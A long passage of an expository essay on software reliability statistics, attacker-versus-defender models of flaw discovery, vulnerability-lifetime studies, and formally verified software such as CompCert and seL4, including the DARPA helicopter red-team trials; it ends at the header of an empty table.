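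Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reached a similar conclusion with classical statistics, which doesn't require any assumption about how plausible each failure rate was beforehand. To be 95% confident that a program meets the target, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, because a program that just misses the target would have only an e^(−3), or 5%, chance of running that long without failing.

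Butler and Finelli considered two ways to avoid such long tests, and rejected both. One was to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening intervals between failures as programmers remove faults. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of the same program, so that the system fails only if several versions fail together. If two versions fail independently, each in one hour out of 100,000, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But the teams may make the same mistake, for example where the specification is hard to understand. To confirm independence by testing, testers would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which would take as long as the test they were trying to avoid.

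Testing can still support less extreme reliability targets. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, if a hundred machines ran for about four days without a failure, or roughly 10,000 hours in total, engineers could justify even odds of surviving another 10,000 hours. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels of reliability that engineers can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends this kind of testing for the most critical software, but acknowledges that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

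### A bound from the number of faults

If testers can estimate how many faults a program started with, they can calculate an upper limit on its average failure rate after a given period of use. *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) showed how.

Suppose that each fault causes failures at its own constant rate, and that programmers correctly remove a fault the first time it causes one.

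1. A fault with rate λ has a chance e^(−λ*t*) of still being there after *t* hours. On average it therefore contributes λe^(−λ*t*) to the program's failure rate at that point.
2. This contribution is small if λ is large, because the programmers have almost certainly removed the fault. It is also small if λ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure.
3. The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λ*t*)e^(−λ*t*), which is zero when λ = 1/*t*. The worst fault is thus one that causes a failure, on average, once in a period as long as the test. It contributes 1/(e*t*), where e is about 2.718.
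4. If the program started with *N* faults, their contributions add up to at most *N*/(e*t*).

A program that started with 1,000 faults and has run on 1,000 machines for a year has had 8.76 million hours of use. Its average failure rate is at most one failure in about 23,800 hours, or 2.7 years of continuous running on one machine. The true rate may be much lower. Even a program that started with a single fault would need about 370 million hours of use to bring the bound down to one failure in a billion hours.

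The result helps explain how software can have many faults and still be quite reliable. The 1,000-fault program would meet the bound even if most of its faults remained, provided they caused failures rarely enough. But calculating the bound requires a value for *N*, which nobody can observe directly. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, a later paper by Bishop and Bloomfield, extended the theory to the chance that a program survives a given period, again starting from an estimate of its faults.

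### When an attacker chooses the inputs

These statistical results all depend on test inputs having the same distribution as inputs in later use. The rate λ of a fault then depends on how often users happen to supply an input that triggers it. An attacker who knows such an input can supply it immediately and repeatedly, however rare it is in ordinary use. Heartbleed is an example, since OpenSSL could have answered ordinary heartbeat messages for thousands of years without leaking anything.

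Karger and Schell deliberately built an extreme case, a hidden way back into Multics called a "trap door". They changed a privileged routine so that it would read or overwrite any word in protected memory if the caller supplied the right 72-bit password, and otherwise behave normally. There are about 4.7 × 10^21 possible passwords, so a tester trying a billion every second would need about 150,000 years to try them all, while Karger and Schell, who knew the password, needed one attempt. They also slipped a harmless change of this kind into the version of Multics that Honeywell distributed, and confirmed that it had reached the Pentagon. They hinted at it in their report, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an odd error turned up during an intensive security audit at General Motors.

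Adams's advice to wait before repairing rare faults is also less sound once there are attackers. A customer can reasonably ignore a fault that appears every 5,000 years if only accidents can trigger it, but if the fault is also a vulnerability, an attacker who learns of it can use it the same day. Many faults are useless to an attacker, but a fault's failure rate in ordinary use doesn't show whether it is one of them.

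An attacker still has to find an input that triggers a flaw, and one who could only try ordinary inputs at random would find rare flaws as slowly as the testers. Karger and Schell instead read the source code for places where the designers had broken their own rules, and within hours found flaws that ordinary use might never have revealed. How attackers and testers fare when both must search became a separate subject of research from 1999.

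To apply the same statistics to attackers' inputs instead of users' inputs, testers would need to know how often attackers will try each input, but attackers change their methods when a repair blocks one of them. Predicting how a language model will respond to a hostile user from a sample of ordinary conversations is difficult for much the same reason.

Testers can also choose strange inputs themselves. In some of their hardware tests, Karger and Schell tried fairly complicated, rarely used forms of instructions that experience had shown to be prone to error. Böck's fuzzer found Heartbleed in much the same way. Such tests are much better at finding vulnerabilities, but testers lose the statistical guarantee. After a week of strange inputs without a failure, they still can't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use or the chance that an attacker will succeed with a stranger input.

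## Why attackers were thought to win, 1999–2026

The maker of a program can search it for flaws before attackers do. But in 1999 a Cambridge technical report by Brady, Anderson and Ball argued that testing a large program soon brings diminishing returns, once the testers have removed the obvious bugs. Two years later its co-author Ross Anderson, a computer scientist (not the Anderson who wrote the Air Force study), used the same statistics to argue that one man searching for flaws in his spare time could beat a government.

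### Paddy and Brian

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson imagined two people looking for bugs in Windows 2000. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer. Brian works for the army and has to find each bug before Paddy does. Anderson supposed that Windows 2000 has 1,000,000 bugs, and that finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. Paddy can spare 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and reports from allied governments, which together equal 10 million hours of testing a year.

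According to Anderson, Paddy finds one bug in the first year and Brian finds 100,000, so there is only a 10% chance that Brian has found Paddy's. Both of Brian's figures are ten times too high. A million bugs, multiplied by 10 million hours and divided by a billion, gives 10,000 bugs and a chance of 1%. Correcting the error strengthens the argument, because Brian is even less likely to have found Paddy's bug. Anderson also wrote that Brian would find it after ten years, by which time Paddy would have found nine more. On the corrected figures, Brian would have only about a 10% chance of finding it by then.

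Anderson concluded that even an attacker with modest resources "can break anything that's at all large and complex", as long as the system has enough different vulnerabilities for the statistics to apply.

### A general formula

Suppose that a program has *N* flaws and that searchers find each one at the same rate, λ per hour. An attacker who searches for *A* hours finds a given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−λ*A*). A defender who searches for *D* hours misses it with probability e^(−λ*D*). If the two search independently and the defender fixes every flaw found, the expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender has missed is

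*N*(1 − e^(−λ*A*)) e^(−λ*D*)

For Paddy and Brian after one year, *N* is 1,000,000, λ is one in a billion, *A* is 1,000 and *D* is 10 million. The formula gives an average of 0.99 flaws, and Paddy's chance of having at least one is 63%.

If Brian instead has 10 billion hours, about 45 of the million flaws remain, and the number Paddy can expect to find falls to about 0.00005, a chance of roughly 1 in 22,000. Brian is almost certain to keep Paddy out despite missing those 45, because Paddy is very unlikely to find any of them in 1,000 hours. The common summary of the attacker's advantage, that an attacker needs to find only one flaw while a defender has to find them all, is therefore wrong in this example.

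Brian could therefore overcome the asymmetry in principle, but it would take a great deal of work. Ten billion hours is a year's work for about five million people. If Paddy recruits one friend with the same amount of spare time, the number of flaws they can expect to find doubles, and Brian needs another 693 million hours to halve it back to where it was.

Anderson considered some ways to help the defender, all of which reduce *N*. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs about 100 volunteers to find one, but their 100,000 hours are still a hundredth of Brian's. A single change might also remove many flaws at once, such as a new compiler that prevents stack overflows, a common kind of buffer overflow. If half of the critical flaws are of this kind, Paddy needs twice as many volunteers.

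Designers can also make the security-critical part of a system so small that testers can find all its bugs, which was the idea behind the Air Force panel's kernel. If that part had 100 flaws and λ stayed the same, Paddy would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one in a year. Anderson doubted such a system would be available soon, because it would make applications harder to write and so deter the developers a platform needs.

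### What the formula leaves out

In real programs some flaws are much easier to find than others. Because 1 − e^(−λ*A*) is never more than λ*A*, Bishop and Bloomfield's reasoning about failure rates applies here too. It shows that the attacker's expected total is at most *NA*/(e*D*), whatever the rates. For Paddy and Brian in the first year, this limit is 37 flaws. If Brian has 10 billion hours, it is 0.04, about 800 times the figure for equal rates. So a defender's extra hours may do much less good than the simple formula suggests.

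The formula also assumes that the two sides search independently and equally well. If they use the same methods, both will tend to find the easy flaws first, and Brian will already have fixed most of what Paddy finds. If Paddy knows a technique that Brian lacks, Brian may miss the flaws it reveals even after many hours of testing.

The formula assumes that *N* is fixed and that fixes are instant. In practice, makers keep adding code, which brings new flaws, and fixes take time. In Anderson's story, Brian sends Microsoft so many bug reports that the company starts filtering them out. Even after a maker publishes a fix, many owners take months to install it, and attackers can learn from the announcement where to look. Some people who find flaws never tell the maker. Anderson pointed out that a US intelligence agency that reports a flaw in Windows protects 250 million Americans, but if it keeps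 quiet it can spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese.

### Do flaws run out?

If defenders find a good share of a program's flaws each year, reports of flaws in old code should become rarer. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, first presented in 2004, Rescorla looked for such a decline in ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. Rescorla found no reliable fall in discoveries as Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 aged. Each had between 39 and 111 recorded flaws. When flaws were grouped by the year they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries.

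Rescorla then pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs. This exaggerates any decline, because a program released in 2000 could not yet have had a five-year-old flaw when the data ended. Even so, the fitted curve implies that about half of the flaws would remain undiscovered after 2.8 years. (The paper itself gives two and a half years in one place and three and a half in another.)

The result calls into question whether hunting for flaws makes software safer. If finding flaws barely reduces how many remain, a flaw that a researcher keeps secret will probably stay unknown, whereas publishing it lets attackers use it on every machine without the fix. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not show that finding and publishing flaws was worth the effort. A critic on a mailing list objected, from long experience, that different people tended to find the same bugs. In a reply headed *Is finding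 security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) called the rate of rediscovery an open question that needed more study.

Failing to detect a decline is weak evidence that there was none. If defenders found 1% of the flaws a year, as in Anderson's example, reports would fall by about 1% a year, which is too slow to detect among 111 flaws. The index also gave only a rough idea of when each flaw had entered the code.

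*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) had better data on one system, OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. Ozment and Schechter searched its old source code by hand to find out when each flaw first appeared. Over seven and a half years and fifteen versions, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which were already present in the first version studied, released in May 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline.

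The rate of discovery declined slowly. It took at least 2.6 years for people to find half of the old flaws. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only one fitted acceptably. Under that model, people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end, which would leave about 42. People were still reporting a flaw from the 1998 code about every six weeks by then. In the same model, each discovery lowers the rate by less than the one before, as expected if people find the easy flaws first. The new data replaced an earlier, more optimistic estimate in Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005).

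Meanwhile, OpenBSD's developers introduced the other 53 vulnerabilities in later versions. Version 2.4 had the most relative to the amount of code changed, 33 per million new or altered lines, perhaps because it introduced encryption software that attracted extra attention. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD until 2020 and the web browser Firefox from 2011 to 2020. Both became less vulnerable over time, but newer code was not necessarily more secure than older code.

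None of these studies could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of security fixes in Mozilla's software rose and fell with the number of people making them. In an extreme case, OpenSSL's developers tripled their monthly changes to the code after Heartbleed, and by the end of 2016 the project had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a short list of known flaws may only mean that a project makes little effort to find them. By the same reasoning, the fall in reports for OpenBSD might partly reflect waning interest in old code.

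### How long attackers can keep a zero-day

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied the question from the attackers' side. They worked at RAND, an American research institute that had obtained the records of a group they call BUSBY. The group developed exploits, which are programs that take advantage of vulnerabilities. The records covered more than 200 exploits for zero-days from 2002 to 2016, and over half of the underlying flaws were still publicly unknown at the end of that period.

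Ablon and Bogart estimated that such a flaw stays secret for an average of 6.9 years after its discovery. About a quarter become public within a year and a half, and another quarter stay secret for more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. By contrast, BUSBY's developers took a median of only 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a working exploit.

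These lifetimes are long, which fits Anderson's picture of searchers who mostly find different bugs. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups and public researchers may use different methods, since automatic testing and manual study of a program often find different flaws. But BUSBY's records cover only successful searches, so they don't show how often its researchers found nothing. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the collection is small and may be untypical, and that critics of secrecy care most about how often hostile governments find the same flaws and keep them secret, which public disclosures don't show.

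The studies give a rough idea of how large λ*D* is in practice. The last column below shows how long defenders would need to find 99% of the flaws in a program at each pace, if all flaws were equally easy to find and nobody added new ones.

| Source | Share of flaws found | λ*D* per year | Years to find 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson's invented example | 1% a year | 0.01 | 460 |
| Ablon and Bogart | 5.7% a year | 0.06 | 78 |
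| Ozment and Schechter | 67.6% in 7.5 years | 0.15 | 31 |
| Rescorla's pooled data | 50% in 2.8 years | 0.25 | 19 |

The studies counted different kinds of flaws, so their figures are not strictly comparable, and Rescorla could not rule out a pace of zero. But by every figure, defenders found flaws faster than in Anderson's example, though still much too slowly to find them all before a program's makers changed it.

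### The rising price of the next flaw

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied what happens when defenders buy more machines. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and recorded when the fuzzers triggered each crash or reached each new piece of code. They estimated the effect of extra machines by dividing these times by the number of machines, which assumes that 100 machines work exactly 100 times as fast as one. Real machines would do somewhat worse because they have to share their results.

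Extra machines found the same flaws proportionally faster. In a set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, 512 machines would take less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. Finding further flaws took many more machines, because each doubling of their number added only about as many new flaws as the previous one.

A likely reason is that flaws differ enormously in how often a random input triggers them. Suppose one input in a million triggers a program's easiest flaw to find, one in ten million the next, and one in a hundred million the one after that. A fuzzer then needs about ten times as many inputs to find each new flaw as it needed for the last. Yet a fuzzer that runs ten times as fast can find the same flaws as before in a tenth of the time.

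Each new bug also gets harder for attackers to find. Google was running fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines. Böhme and Falk imagine that these stop finding new bugs, so Google uses 100 times as many machines for a month, finds five more critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 100 times as many machines again, or 250 million, to find at most five bugs that Google had missed. Böhme and Falk put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google used, finds one at about 15% or less. That seems too low, since five bugs for a hundredfold increase is about 0.75 bugs for each doubling.

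The formula for Paddy and Brian looks different if flaws are spread out in this way. Suppose that there are *k* flaws in every tenfold range of rates. Since

∫ (1 − e^(−λ*A*)) e^(−λ*D*) dλ/λ = ln(1 + *A*/*D*),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity, the attacker's expected number of flaws is *k* log₁₀(1 + *A*/*D*). Paddy has one hour for every 10,000 of Brian's. If *k* is 2.5, which corresponds to Google's five bugs for a hundredfold increase, Paddy can expect only about 0.0001 flaws. If *k* is 100,000, as it would be for a million flaws spread over ten such ranges, Paddy can expect about four. A weak attacker can therefore beat a strong defender if there are a great many flaws that the defender has only just failed to reach. If there are few, the attacker needs resources closer to the defender's, or a better method. Böhme and Falk's results apply to attackers who use the same fuzzer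 as the defender, not to those who read the code, as Karger and Schell did.

### Why makers ship flaws

Most makers could search for flaws for longer before release, but Anderson's main argument in 2001 was that they often have good reasons not to.

In many software markets, a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers find it expensive to switch, so an early lead can last for years. Anderson described the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and called it perfectly rational in such markets. Platform owners also need other companies to write applications, and strict security makes that work harder.

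Buyers can't see how many flaws a product has. Anderson borrowed the economist Akerlof's example of a town with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer about $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are for sale, and once buyers notice this, the price drops to $1,000. A software maker who spends heavily on removing flaws has the same trouble charging more for the result.

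Independent evaluation could help buyers, but under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products, the maker chooses and pays the evaluator. Anderson argued that makers therefore look for the most lenient evaluator, and reported that the scheme had worked unsatisfactorily in all of the half dozen disputed cases he had been involved in.

Anderson's best evidence that incentives matter comes from cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. The comparison concerns fraud in general, not software flaws, and the countries differed in other ways. But it suggests that some failures that look inevitable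 happen because the people who could prevent them don't pay for the damage.

### Waiting to see where attacks come

Even a defender who bears the whole loss may do best to wait before adding protection. Rainer Böhme (not the Böhme of the fuzzing study) and Tyler Moore showed this in 2009 with their "iterated weakest link" model. The defender faces several possible attacks and is unsure which is cheapest to carry out, while the attacker knows. In each round, the defender decides what to protect, and the attacker then uses the cheapest attack that remains.

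In an invented example, a system has ten weak points that cost $100,000 each to protect, and only two are cheap enough to be worth attacking. A defender who doesn't know which two can either spend $1 million to protect all ten in advance or wait for the two attacks and then protect only those points. If each attack does $150,000 of damage, waiting costs $500,000 in total. Waiting is the worse choice only if each attack does more than $400,000 of damage.

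After British banks introduced payment cards with chips, criminals kept copying cards but used them at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud in purchases made without the physical card also rose much more than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began giving customers card readers for online payments.

The model gives a software maker a reason to release a product with unknown flaws and repair the ones that outsiders find. The reason is weaker if the maker can cheaply learn where the flaws are. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work before release, which makes the defender less uncertain and attacks more expensive. Waiting for outsiders to find flaws is also a bad policy if the first attack could be catastrophic, or if customers suffer the damage and the maker counts only its own losses.

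If makers often choose to leave flaws for others to find, that would explain why complex systems are usually broken after release. The record of such failures would then be poor evidence that makers could not have afforded to prevent them.

### If searching becomes cheaper for both sides

In 2026 AI made it much cheaper to search for flaws. Anderson's argument, restated for that year, would be that attackers gain the most from this, because they need only one flaw. Whether the formula supports this depends on how much cheaper searching becomes. Suppose that both Paddy and Brian get the same AI, and that each hour of their time now does the work of many:

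| Hours of work done in one hour | Paddy's expected number of flaws that Brian has missed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 |

A speed-up helps Paddy at first. If it is hundredfold, Paddy finds about 100 flaws in a year, and Brian finds only 63% of the million. If it is a thousandfold, Brian finds all but about 45, and Paddy is unlikely to have found any that Brian missed.

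If the flaws are instead spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, Paddy's expected number depends only on the ratio of *A* to *D*, so speeding up both sides equally does not change it. An attacker would gain only by getting the new tools sooner than the defender, using them better or spending more on them.

Both calculations assume that the maker fixes each flaw as soon as Brian finds it. In Anderson's story, Microsoft could not keep up with Brian's reports even at his original speed. At a thousand times that speed, he would send the company almost a million reports in a year.

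## CompCert and seL4: proofs about real software, 1979–2026

However little effort it takes to search for flaws, searching can only make the remaining ones fewer and harder to find. A proof could show that there are none. The Air Force panel had this in mind in 1972 when it asked for a kernel small enough to analyse completely. For decades afterwards, many computer scientists doubted that anyone would prove a program in actual use correct, or that such a proof would deserve much trust.

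### The objection of 1979

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the best-known case for doubting program proofs in 1979, in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs". They argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading it, explaining it to each other and using it in their own work, which exposes mistakes. Nobody would do this for a proof about a program, they thought, because such proofs are long, shallow and dull. If a computer checked the proof instead, people would have to take the result on faith. The three also expected the specification of a real system to be about as long and error-prone as the system itself, and saw no reason why success with short textbook algorithms should carry over to large programs that keep changing.

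Buyers were unenthusiastic too. From 1983 the US Department of Defense rated the security of computer systems, and its highest class required a mathematical analysis of the design, though not of the code. Few makers reached that class, and their systems sold poorly. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on a security kernel for its VAX computers, then cancelled it in 1990, partly because it expected too few sales. This history is better evidence of weak demand than of limits on what engineers could prove.

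### CompCert

A compiler can put a flaw into a program whose source code is correct, so a proof about source code is worth less if the compiler has bugs. In 2005 Xavier Leroy, of the French research institute INRIA, began work on CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a version that translates a large subset of the language C into instructions for the PowerPC processor. Leroy wrote both the compiler and its proof in Coq, a proof assistant, which helps people construct a proof and checks every step.

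Roughly, the theorem is that if CompCert successfully compiles a C program, the machine code does only what the C program could have done. The theorem applies only to programs whose behaviour the C language defines, and it gives no guarantee when CompCert stops with an error message instead of producing code.

Rice's theorem was no obstacle, because Leroy chose the translation steps and only had to prove that those steps preserve meaning. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) presents a version with nine intermediate languages between C and assembly code. Each step makes a small change, and the whole translation preserves meaning because every step does. One step moves side effects out of expressions, and another decides which variables to keep in the processor's registers. Some steps make the program faster. If a program sets *x* to 3 and then computes *x* + 4, the compiler can replace the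 sum with 7, provided that nothing changes *x* in between. The proof for this step has to show, for every possible program, that the compiler makes the replacement only when the answer stays the same.

By 2011 CompCert and its proof had taken 50,000 lines of Coq and four person-years. The proof did not cover the step just after parsing that rewrites some C features, such as bit-fields, in terms of simpler ones.

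### Six processor-years of random programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested the proof unusually well in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs and avoids anything the language leaves undefined, so each program has a single correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If two results differ, at least one compiler is wrong, so the testers don't need to know the right answer in advance.

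Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One of their examples is a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255. The C compiler that came with a 2008 release of Ubuntu Linux translated it into code that returned true.

Earlier versions of CompCert had errors too, but these were outside the part that Leroy had proved, in the unproved early steps and in the description of the PowerPC processor, which the proof assumed was correct. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the middle of CompCert, although they found bugs in that part of all the other compilers. After about six years of processor time, they found no program that the early 2011 development version compiled wrongly.

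This search came with a comparison that most failed searches for bugs lack, because the same tool had found bugs in every other compiler. CompCert may have done better partly because it optimises programs less aggressively than its larger rivals, which gives it fewer chances to go wrong. That doesn't so easily explain why CompCert's own errors were all in the parts the proof didn't cover. The blog that Lipton helps to write repeated the result in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), under the heading "Formal Methods as Bugscreen".

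### The layers of the seL4 proof

An operating system's kernel runs with full privileges, so a single flaw in it can expose everything else on the machine. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) starts from the "general wisdom" that "bugs in any sizeable code base are inevitable" and presents a kernel meant to be an exception. The kernel, also called seL4, is a microkernel, which means it does only what needs full privileges, such as dividing up memory and processor time and passing messages between programs. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

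The proof connects descriptions of the kernel at different levels of detail. Scheduling, the choice of which thread (a running sequence of instructions) gets the processor next, shows how they differ:

- The abstract specification describes what the kernel does. Its scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does nothing.
- The executable specification describes how. Its scheduler searches a set of queues, starting with the highest priority. The team wrote this level as a working prototype in the language Haskell and translated it automatically into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.
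- The C code carries out the same search with pointers and tightly packed data. Programmers wrote it by hand to make it fast.
- The binary code consists of the instructions that the processor runs.

Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification, which in turn refines the abstract one. For each refinement, they defined when a state of the lower level matches a state of the upper level. They then showed that, from any pair of matching states, every step the lower level can take has a counterpart in the upper level that leads to another pair of matching states. If the two levels match at the start, they match after every step, so the C code never does anything the abstract specification doesn't allow.

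The proof assumes that user programs can change any memory they can reach and call the kernel with any arguments. It therefore covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones, and nobody has to estimate how often attackers will try each input.

Most of the work went into invariants, statements that remain true whenever the kernel runs. One example is that every backward link in a queue points to the right element. *seL4*, a shorter account that the team published in 2010, reports about 80 invariants for the executable specification. Showing that no operation in the kernel breaks any of them took 80% of the effort of connecting the two specifications.

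The 2009 proof stopped at the C code and assumed that the compiler was correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a later proof that removed this assumption for one version of the kernel by comparing the finished binary with the C code. Unlike Leroy, the seL4 team kept using GCC, an ordinary compiler without a proof, and showed that it had translated this particular program correctly. The proof still assumed that the hardware, start-up code, handwritten assembly and cache management were correct, and developers have since found small defects in some of these.

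### How a missing check stops the proof

The abstract specification of seL4 contains no rule against buffer overflows, yet the proof excludes them. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a kernel keeps a table with 16 slots, numbered 0 to 15, and lets programs store a value in one of them:

```
store(i, v):
    slot[i] = v
```

According to the specification, if *i* is between 0 and 15, slot *i* receives the value *v*, and otherwise the caller gets an error message. Nothing else changes in either case.

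1. A program may call `store` with any *i*, so the proof has to cover *i* = 20.
2. In the specification, this call returns an error and leaves memory as it was.
3. The C code writes *v* five places beyond the end of the table, over whatever the kernel keeps there.
4. The resulting state matches nothing that the specification allows, so the refinement proof cannot go through. The person writing it is left with an unproved statement, that *i* is at most 15, and sees that the code lacks a check.

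A programmer can add a bounds check or prove an invariant that makes it unnecessary. Klein and colleagues had to prove that every array and pointer access in the verified C code stays within bounds. If the proof is complete and its assumptions are true, that code has no buffer overflows, including ones that no tester has thought to look for. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists other errors that the proof excludes, such as using memory after freeing it.

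The range checker for small programs described earlier also rules out bad reads, but it would accept a kernel that delivers a message to the wrong program. The refinement proof would fail for that kernel, because the specification determines which program receives each message. The proof therefore rules out even errors that belong to no known class.

By the time the team began to verify the C code in earnest, students had used the kernel in several projects and developers were adapting it to another processor. Klein and colleagues report that this early use uncovered 16 defects, and that the proof then uncovered another 144. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification. In one case, an interrupt controller returned 0xFF to mean that no interrupt was waiting, but one line of code checked for zero. Many of the defects could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability.

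### Integrity and confidentiality

seL4's abstract specification is about 4,900 lines long, so a reader could easily overlook something harmful that it allows. The team therefore proved some shorter statements that are closer to what people want from a kernel.

In seL4 a program can use an object, such as a region of memory or a channel for messages, only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the object and lists what the holder may do with it. The designer of a system sets out in a policy which components may affect which others. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes three results about such policies:

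- Authority confinement means that no component ever gains more authority than the policy gives it.
- Integrity means that no component can change data unless the policy allows it to.
- Confidentiality means that no component can learn about another without permission.

Authority confinement answers Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's question of whether a right could ever spread to somebody unauthorised, but only for seL4's own set of rules and under policies that meet certain conditions.

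Refinement carries integrity from the abstract specification to the C code without further work, but not confidentiality. The abstract scheduler may pick any ready thread. If the C code always picked thread A when a secret bit was 1 and thread B when it was 0, the specification would allow either choice, but anyone who could see which thread ran would learn the secret. The team had to remove such choices from the specification and then repair the proofs that depended on it, which took 18.5 person-months.

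The confidentiality theorem doesn't cover timing, so a program may still be able to infer something about other programs from how long its own operations take.

### The price

| Work on seL4, up to 2014 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proving that the C code meets the specification | 20.5 |
| Proving a faster route for common messages | 0.4 |
| Proving integrity | 0.6 |
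| Proving confidentiality | 3.4 |
| Proving that the binary matches the C code | 2 |
| Specifying and proving how access rights are set out | 2 |

The proofs thus took about 13 times as much work as the kernel. Klein and colleagues put the cost of the kernel and its main correctness proof at $362 per line of code, or roughly $3.1 million in total. About nine of the 20.5 person-years went into general tools that other projects could reuse, so the team forecast that a similar kernel and proof would take eight person-years and cost $127 per line. The usual figure for conventional high-assurance software was $1,000 per line (an earlier paper mistyped it as $10,000), but this was an industry rule of thumb, so comparisons with it are rough.

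Developers must also update the seL4 proof when they change the code. The proof was about 200,000 lines long in 2009. By 2014 the proofs and specifications totaled 480,000 lines, and *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports more than a million lines of proof. A small new system call took a day to write and about a week to verify. Another change altered less than 5% of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. The team no longer had to fix bugs in the verified code, however.

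Verification also slowed the kernel a little. In 2014 the verified version needed 227 processor cycles to deliver a short message, compared with 188 for the best unverified version.

### Attacks on a helicopter

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested whether a verified kernel helps when most of the software around it has no proof. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) hired professional attackers as a red team, once called a tiger team. In 2013 the team broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself, and gained enough control to crash or divert it.

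Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software on the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs a second computer that does the flying. The original was one large application running on Linux. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how they first ran it unchanged on seL4. That step alone added no security. They then split the application into parts that could communicate only through a few narrow channels, and rewrote the critical parts as small separate programs. The camera software stayed on Linux, and everyone expected it to have vulnerabilities.

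In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher, who had founded the programme, explains that the red team's code ran in the partition with the camera software. The attackers had full control of Linux there, as if they had already broken in, and could read all the code and documentation. Their task was to reach the helicopter's critical systems from that partition. In February 2017 they attacked during a flight, with a safety pilot on board, using the camera software and a virus on a USB stick. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation, and the pilot never had to touch the controls.

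Cofer (2018) reports that the programme also tested a quadcopter in much the same way. According to Heiser (2022), DARPA invited visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2021 to "steal this drone", and every attack failed.

The helicopter trials are stronger evidence than most failed break-ins, because the attackers had already broken into the earlier helicopter's system and started with access inside the new one's. But besides changing the kernel, the engineers had isolated the components, encrypted the communications and written critical code in a language that prevents memory errors, so the trials can't show how much the proof contributed. Nobody proved the whole system secure, and the argument connecting the kernel's theorems to the safety of the flight was partly informal.

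### Coverage in 2026

"seL4 is verified" is true only of particular configurations. Proofcraft (2026), a company led by members of the original team, announced three advances in 2026:

- On 1 June it released a verified scheduler that can switch between several timetables. Until then, a system that relied on the confidentiality proof had to keep one fixed timetable for as long as it ran.
- On 29 June it completed the main correctness proof for the real-time version of seL4 on RISC-V processors. That version is for machines such as cars, which run critical and less critical programs on the same processor.
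- On 21 August it completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

The table combines these announcements with seL4's *Verified Configurations* and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

| Configuration | C code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
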